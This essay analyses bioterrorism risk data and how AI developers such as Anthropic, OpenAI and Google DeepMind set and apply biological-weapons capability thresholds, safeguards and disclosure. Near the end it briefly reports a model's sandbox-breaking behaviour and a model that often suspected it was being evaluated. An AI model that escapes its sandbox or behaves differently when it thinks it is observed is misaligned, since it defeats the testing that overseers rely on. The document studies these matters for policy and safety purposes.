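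Systematic data are fairly recent. Binder and Ackerman complained in *Pick Your POICN* (2021) that most scholarship on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism relied on theorising without data or on a handful of famous cases. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes START's current database, which has 593 such events from 1990 to 2024, including abandoned plots. About 22% involved biology. Of the 284 events that reached an attack or attempted attack, 28 were biological. Since 2011, all the biological ones have used toxins, which are poisons from living organisms and can't spread from person to person.

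Binder finds that the perpetrators generally had little chemical or biological skill. Sophisticated biological attempts were extremely rare and occurred only in criminal cases involving insiders. Individuals account for 14% of all events but, by Righetti's count, 48 of 130 biological ones, or 37%. This gives some support to AI evaluators, who often imagine a lone attacker, though most of the biological cases involved groups or people of unknown affiliation.

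The database relies entirely on public sources, so the counts partly reflect what governments choose to announce. Chinese authorities, for example, reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two in all the other years. Success rates also depend on how many failed plots researchers hear about. Righetti reports that W. Seth Carus, who compiled an earlier history of biological terrorism and crime, found 14 terrorist cases in the twentieth century and that the perpetrators acquired an agent in eight of them (57%). The rate for biological cases in the START database is 20%.

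The perpetrators in the two most famous cases had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo had members who had studied science at university, and Righetti puts its spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million in current money, out of a fortune of at least $500 million. The group gave up on biological agents after several failures and made a chemical weapon instead. Bruce Ivins, whom investigators held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, had both training and access because he worked with anthrax as a researcher at a US Army laboratory. Investigators suspected that he wanted to revive support for a vaccine programme he had worked on. He died before any trial, so no court tested that account. If it is right, the most skilled attacker on record was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

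### Does difficulty or lack of interest explain the rarity?

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that biological terrorism has been rare mostly because of technical limits, and that many people and groups would be motivated to attempt it if the technology were widely available. If so, an AI system that made the work easier would lead to many more attempts. The increase would be much smaller if few people wanted such a weapon.

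There are good reasons to doubt that many people or states want to use biological weapons. Righetti notes that most terrorists want attention or political gains, which a bombing can achieve with much less effort, and that a contagious disease could kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that aren't contagious. But doomsday cults and some extreme environmentalists may have no group they want to spare, and a person acting alone has fewer allies to worry about. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, considers large-scale biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. It is more worried about terrorists and apocalyptic groups, given their record of attempts.

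Trained biologists partly test estimates of how many people would try to start an epidemic, because difficulty does not explain why they refrain. By Righetti's figures, about 30,000 people with biology PhDs could already do the necessary laboratory work. If that number had been constant for 20 years, it would amount to 600,000 person-years, apparently without a publicly known attempt. Some answers in his survey implied that as many as 100 per million biologists would try each year, which would have meant about 60 attempts. Finding none rules out rates above roughly 5 per million per year at the usual 95% confidence level. Righetti's own estimate is 0.3 per million. The lack of known attempts is therefore evidence against the highest survey answers, but it can't distinguish a rate of 0.3 from 0.003, and it isn't evidence against any of them if the authorities kept attempts secret.

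For science graduates without a PhD, Righetti's different methods give bounds from 0.00002 to 100 attempts per million people a year. One estimate between these extremes, based on a comparison with plots to assassinate US presidents, looks too high. He counts 32 plots in 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million person-years. If these are the 32 plots since the Second World War that he mentions elsewhere, the US population over that period adds up to nearly 20 billion person-years, and the rate would be about 0.002.

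### The Sandberg and Nelson model

Even if everyone were equally willing to attack, it would be unclear whether the many people with little skill or the few with a lot posed the greater danger. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a model to compare them. In the model, actors who intend to cause a biological event must pass several independent steps to do so. They differ in "power", meaning their abilities and resources. As power increases, the chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, which is near zero for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty. Power is distributed according to a power law, so weak actors are very common and powerful ones very rare.

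In a simplified example with invented numbers, a million weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing each step, while 100 powerful actors each have a 90% chance.

| Number of steps | Successes among a million weak actors | Successes among 100 powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 81 |

A weak actor is nine times less likely to pass any one step, and therefore about 530,000 times less likely to pass six (9⁶). This far outweighs the weak actors' numerical advantage of 10,000 to one. With only two steps, a weak actor is 81 times less likely to succeed, so weak actors as a group are more likely to succeed than powerful ones. *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) reports the same pattern. If an event occurred, the expected perpetrator would be powerful, but weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls.

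When the steps of an attack differ in difficulty, the hardest one matters most, as in bottleneck analysis. Suppose a million weak actors and 100 powerful ones attempt an attack, and one step stops all but one of the weak actors and half of the powerful ones. Even if everyone passes all the other steps, only one weak actor succeeds, compared with 50 powerful ones.

Montague (2023), replying to Sandberg and Nelson, summarises their paper as arguing that weak actors as a class pose most of the danger. That is nearly the reverse of the main result in the paper's abstract, though it fits the case with few steps. Montague also notes their concession that a single much harder step might overturn their conclusion about who poses the greatest threat. People who cite the model for either view therefore need to say how many steps they assume and how hard each one is.

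### Whether motive and skill go together

The simplified example assumes that weak and powerful actors are equally willing to attack. If powerful actors were 100 times less willing, their 53 successes in the six-step case would fall to about 0.5, and weak actors would have more successes. Which group poses the greater threat therefore depends on how willingness to attack varies with skill, which assessors rarely estimate.

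Maryland Today, a University of Maryland publication, reports that two researchers found no evidence that education affects whether an extremist pursues chemical or biological weapons. They compared START's data on violent extremists with its data on people who pursued such weapons. The study was exploratory and covered only people who were already extremists, so education might still affect who becomes one.

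Righetti assumes that biology PhDs are ten times as likely to try to cause an epidemic as other science graduates, and 30 times as likely as everyone else. He reasons that they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed, so the effort looks more worthwhile to them. This assumption is largely why PhDs account for 70% of the baseline risk. If all three groups were equally likely to try, the PhDs' share would be about 13%.

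### Novices or skilled people

AI evaluators have tested novices in the laboratory and on written tasks, but trained biologists only on written tasks. RAND's red teams also played the part of organised groups. Righetti lists five kinds of attacker, from an untrained individual to a highly capable team that probably has state support. His model covers only the two smallest.

Hersman and Cassidy Nelson (of the risk-chain model) object that AI safety work concentrates too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist", leaving states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Others were already more worried about skilled people. In 2022, the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin wrote in CTC Sentinel, a terrorism journal published at the US Military Academy, that the main new risks came from scientists with questionable motives, groups backed by hostile states, and irresponsible experimenters.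 Tom Inglesby, who helped design Dark Winter, told The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the Dangers of AI and Biosecurity* that AI enabling an untrained person to make a dangerous pathogen was not his dominant concern at the time. Scholars had a similar dispute before language models existed. Tucker warned that commercial kits would make synthetic biology accessible to "biohackers", while *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* listed the threat from amateur biologists as a myth.

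The main argument for testing skilled people first is that they are likely to benefit from a new model before beginners do, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. If developers add safeguards only when a trial shows that novices succeed, skilled attackers may already have had the same help for years.

The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. By Righetti's figures, 220 million people have the means to attempt an attack but no biology PhD, while 150,000 have both. If one person in a million in each group wanted to cause an epidemic, there would be 220 would-be attackers in the first group and 0.15 in the second. An AI system that helped even a small share of the 220 could matter more than one that helped every would-be attacker with a PhD.

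The six-step example shows what the two sides disagree about. If AI raises a weak actor's chance at each step from 10% to 30%, and a powerful actor's from 90% to 95%, successes rise from one to 729 among the weak and from 53 to 74 among the powerful. But if weak actors can't judge the advice, so that their chance rises only to 12% while that of the powerful reaches 99%, successes rise from one to three among the weak and from 53 to 94 among the powerful. Active Site's result is closer to the second case, at least for laboratory work with models from mid-2025. Righetti's position allows for both, since he thinks experts account for much of the present risk and novices for most of the possible increase. Developers who accept this would need to test novices to see when the number of capable people is about to jump, and also test experts, because trials with novices give no early warning about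 them.

### Evidence from real users

Observing what people do with AI may be the most direct way to learn about intent. Righetti mentions that some people with extreme ideologies have experimented with it, and cites the 2025 bombing in Palm Springs, California. The case is evidence that some extremists use AI, but because the attacker used a bomb, it is better evidence of a willingness to cause harm than of any interest in biology.

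AI developers can see suspicious requests from their users, but a request is weak evidence of a plan. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, ten of them want a biological weapon, and a filter flags all ten along with one in 10,000 of everyone else. Of the roughly 10,010 flagged users, only about 0.1% want a weapon. The rest might be students, novelists or researchers testing the safeguards. To pick out the ten, an investigator would need to know what else the flagged users had done, such as whether they had bought equipment or contacted an extremist group.

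Companies usually don't have information about who would attack and why. Hersman and Nelson point out that companies lack classified intelligence about threats, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. They propose partnerships in which staff with security clearances would examine both. Court records are better evidence of motive, because prosecutors often have to prove what a defendant intended, but they cover only people the authorities caught and charged. Binder argues that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. Chatbot conversations could preserve traces of plots that people abandoned before the police or courts learned of them.

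## How AI developers turn the evidence into a decision

An AI developer tests a new model to help decide whether to release it and with what restrictions. The developer compares the model with a capability threshold, a written description of the level of ability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Staff and outside specialists run benchmarks, red-team exercises and sometimes uplift trials. Senior managers then judge whether the model has reached the threshold, and the company publishes a report. No test directly measures the abilities the thresholds describe, so the decision still depends on expert judgment, as the older assessments did.

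### The thresholds and the attackers they describe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and use it. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do as much harm as Covid-19 or more. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from leading universities could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. The policy gives "hundreds" as an example of how many such specialists there are.

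Epoch AI found in a June 2025 comparison that the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described similar attackers. The harms listed below for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from their 2025 frameworks.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: people with basic technical training; existing kinds of weapon | CB-2: well-resourced teams; new weapons |
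| OpenAI | "High": people with few resources and moderate scientific training; known threats | "Critical": well-resourced experts; new threats |
| Google DeepMind | "CCL-1": people with few resources and moderate scientific training; mass-casualty attacks | None in Epoch AI's comparison |

The Frontier Model Forum calls the same two concerns lowering the barriers to entry and raising the ceiling of harm. A model can lower the barriers without advancing biology if it reduces the expertise people need to use what already exists.

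For CB-2, Anthropic compares a team using the new model with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a series of small improvements could escape notice. If each new model made a team 20% more effective than the last one did, no single release would look alarming, but after ten releases the team would be about six times as effective (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2).

The CB-2 definition also describes scarce human expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to new weapons. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that shared knowledge and organisation are important, a model could match the specialist on every test and still not enable the team to finish the project.

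### Why "cannot rule out" can be enough

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced this rule with a requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve in advance.

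Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, the company could release a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds or it had "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) safeguards. These include software classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and security measures against theft of the model. A model that might or might not have reached a threshold therefore needed the ASL-3 safeguards unless the company could show that its abilities were far enough below it.

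A developer can be right to restrict a model it thinks is probably harmless if a missed danger would cost far more than an unnecessary safeguard. Suppose safeguards would cost the developer and its users $10 million, a dangerous model without them would cause $10 billion in expected harm, and the safeguards would prevent half of that harm. They are worth applying if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.2%, since 0.002 × 0.5 × $10 billion is $10 million.

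The rule becomes less informative as models improve. Once every leading model does well on the available tests, developers can't rule out danger for any of them, and saying so no longer distinguishes a slightly worrying model from a very worrying one.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report, other staff comment on it, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, receive the report after the decision. They have to approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway. Unlike the members of a National Academies committee, the people who make this decision run a company that earns money from the model. Epoch AI points out that developers have an incentive to test or report too little,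 because a worrying result means extra work and restrictions.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional" measure. The company said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4, although it had been possible for every earlier model. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for helping people with basic training.

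Anthropic reported ten evaluations of biological risk for Opus 4, from knowledge questions to a trial in which people planned to acquire a weapon. Epoch AI calls the company's path from these results to its decision "rather opaque", but the general logic is clear. Anthropic had ruled out the danger for earlier models because they scored low, and Opus 4 scored too well for that. The decision therefore rested more on the loss of this reassurance than on direct evidence of danger.

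In July 2025, OpenAI similarly took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run software, as "High" in biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Active Site's laboratory trial later found no significant benefit to novices from models of the same period. That result is a reason not to read "cannot rule out" as "probably can". It doesn't show that either company was wrong to be cautious, because the trial did not rule out a moderate effect and the companies had to decide before anyone knew the result. But neither company claimed that chatbots enabled amateurs to make weapons in 2025, and their decisions are not proof of it.

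### Anthropic's verdicts on later models

The higher threshold soon became harder to rule out too. *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi's commentary on that model's release, describes keeping it at ASL-3 as "a non-trivial decision" and reports that Anthropic was prioritizing work on the next level of safeguards for biological and similar weapons. By April 2026, Anthropic's language about the lower threshold had changed. *CB Threat Models*, an independent summary, reports the verdict on Claude Mythos Preview as "likely crossed" for CB-1, citing specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time. This is a stronger claim than the one about Opus 4, and it rests on positive evidence that the model helped.

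Some decisions rely mainly on comparing one model with another. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not go beyond the abilities of the company's most capable model. Comparison is an efficient way to assess a weaker model, but any mistake in assessing the stronger model carries over to the weaker one's assessment.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities and judged that it had not reached CB-2. Experts had tested the model in exercises run by people, and automated tests covered both thresholds. The automated tests included the Virology Capabilities Test for CB-1 and computational work on biological sequences for CB-2. Anthropic combined these results into a judgment that it called "much less clear" than for previous models, and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

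In 2025, Anthropic acted as if Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold because it was unsure whether the model had. In 2026, the company was unsure about the higher threshold but did not declare it crossed, partly because it had rewritten its policy in February. According to *Section 2*, the new version puts less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

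The verdict also made less practical difference than it seems. Anthropic released the model to a small number of trusted partners as Mythos 5 and to the general public as Fable 5, which had extra classifiers that blocked work in biology. For a model that reaches CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and Fable 5's classifiers already seem to do much of this. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry go further, calling for a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic says it can't commit to these on its own.

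Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 two weeks before it published these verdicts. Anthropic (2026) said the 26 May revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page on a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, describes the earlier wording as focusing on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that can significantly help well-resourced attackers seems closer to the old description than to the new one, so the change may have affected the verdict.

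Changing a standard shortly before applying it can be acceptable. Hong and colleagues also changed a pass mark, but they did so without knowing which participants had used AI. Anthropic had presumably begun testing Mythos 5 by late May and had no comparable protection against bias. It did announce the change publicly, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on it. The clearest check would be to judge Mythos 5 under both wordings.

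Like Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, was judged to have reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The newest release, which Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covered in November, is Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again a single model with two sets of safeguards. When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos through a life sciences verification programme.

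Developers also keep adjusting safeguards after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 then blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Fewer blocks don't necessarily mean weaker protection, since nearly all the people a broad filter stops may be honest researchers. Anthropic reportedly considers the newer safeguards as robust as before. But the threshold doesn't determine how much a model should block, so two models with the same CB-1 verdict can block very different amounts.

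Evidence from real users may come to matter as much as test results. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that state-backed research groups were among the users. That headline goes further than Anthropic's statement, because research that could support a weapon may also have a legitimate purpose. Still, trained scientists and state-backed groups resemble the attackers in CB-2 much more than the beginners in CB-1.

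### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

Shortly after the Opus 4 decision, Epoch AI reviewed what eight developers had published about biological risk. It found no results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, though xAI had written in a draft policy that it had considered using four tests. Meta reported testing its Llama 4 models but gave almost no details beyond the use of red teams.

Benchmarks made up four of Anthropic's ten evaluations (40%), two of OpenAI's four (50%) and four of Google DeepMind's five (80%). These numbers are so small that one more red-team exercise at OpenAI would have reduced its share to 40%. The counts also give equal weight to a quick set of questions and a long trial. Still, they show that developers relied heavily on benchmarks, the cheapest kind of evidence, and had little evidence of any kind.

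Epoch AI had trouble interpreting most of the other evaluations because the developers left out basic information about their methods. For instance, OpenAI's report on its o3 and o4-mini models mentioned red-teaming of the safeguards against biological misuse but not whether the red-teamers were experts. Reports often omitted how hard the testers had tried to get the best performance from a model. Readers also had few ways to compare companies. Epoch AI considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but outsiders could not tell how it would have done in Anthropic's trial on acquiring weapons.

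In that trial, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, and Anthropic wrote that a fivefold uplift would indicate "significant additional risk". If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible uplift is fourfold, so even a model that gave everyone a perfect score would have stayed below the threshold. Epoch AI acknowledges that the scale may have gone above 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish the range.

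Anthropic also gave a threshold of 0.8 for "raw uplift", without a clear definition. Epoch AI suggests this might be the share of the AI group's score that is due to AI:

raw uplift = (score with AI − score without AI) / score with AI

At a fivefold uplift this equals (5 − 1) / 5, or 0.8, which fits the published figure. On this reading, the two thresholds are the same limit in different forms. The second has the same problem as the first, because with a baseline of 25% and a maximum of 100%, raw uplift can't exceed 0.75.

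The possible error doesn't seem to have made Anthropic complacent, since it applied the stronger safeguards anyway. A company that relied on the number alone might have released the model without them. Outsiders could notice the problem only because Anthropic had published a numerical threshold and a baseline. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published clear risk thresholds for individual tests, so outsiders could not check for a similar fault.

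Epoch AI concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic's precaution was largely justified. These conclusions are compatible because justifying a precaution takes much less evidence than establishing that the models have this ability. The review describes the situation in mid-2025, and its criticism about missing results applies to the models released by then.

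### Secrecy and outside checks

The missing score range resembles an omission in Homeland Security's 2006 assessment, which gave scaled results without the total behind them. In both cases outsiders lacked a figure they needed to check the result. Government assessors and AI developers both cite security as a reason for withholding information, although security was not the department's main defence of the scaling.

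Developers have good reason to withhold some of this material. The scoring guide for a test of weapons planning describes what a good plan contains, so publishing it could help an attacker. A detailed account of where a model fails would show attackers which gaps they have to fill by other means. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without having gained the ability being tested.

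None of these reasons explains why a developer would omit the maximum score, the number of participants or the graders' qualifications. RAND published most such details about its 2024 red teams without printing their attack plans. Epoch AI also doubts that security explains every omission. Anthropic's current policy lets it remove material from its risk reports to protect the public, but also to protect trade secrets and privacy or to meet legal obligations. Since July 2026, the policy has required the company to disclose each removal and aim to give a brief reason, so readers can at least see where something is missing.

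Testing by outsiders is a partial remedy. A government institute can examine dangerous answers in private and compare them with secret intelligence. In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of five models without naming them, so readers couldn't connect the results to a product. Outside testers may also lack access before a release, when their findings could still change the decision. The institute did test the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release, as did the research organisation METR and a group called Frontier Design. However, Help Net Security mentions their work in connection with the model's own unsafe behaviour, so it may not be evidence about biology. Another problem for outside testers is that this model suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

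The other remedy is to let independent experts read the full report. The National Research Council's committee found a mistaken formula in the 2006 model because it could examine how the model worked. Anthropic has adopted a similar approach, in which external reviewers are to see nearly everything, publish their disagreements and say whether the redactions were reasonable. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company or depend entirely on AI developers for their income. But Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of their receiving the report, so the comments may arrive after it has made its decision.

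Such a review is required only when a report has significant removals and covers a model that has reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Reaching CB-1 or CB-2 does not trigger one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time, and Anthropic says it is working towards making outside review a regular practice. For now, the company could decide that a model had narrowly missed CB-2, remove the evidence from the public report for good security reasons, and have no obligation to show it to an outside reviewer.
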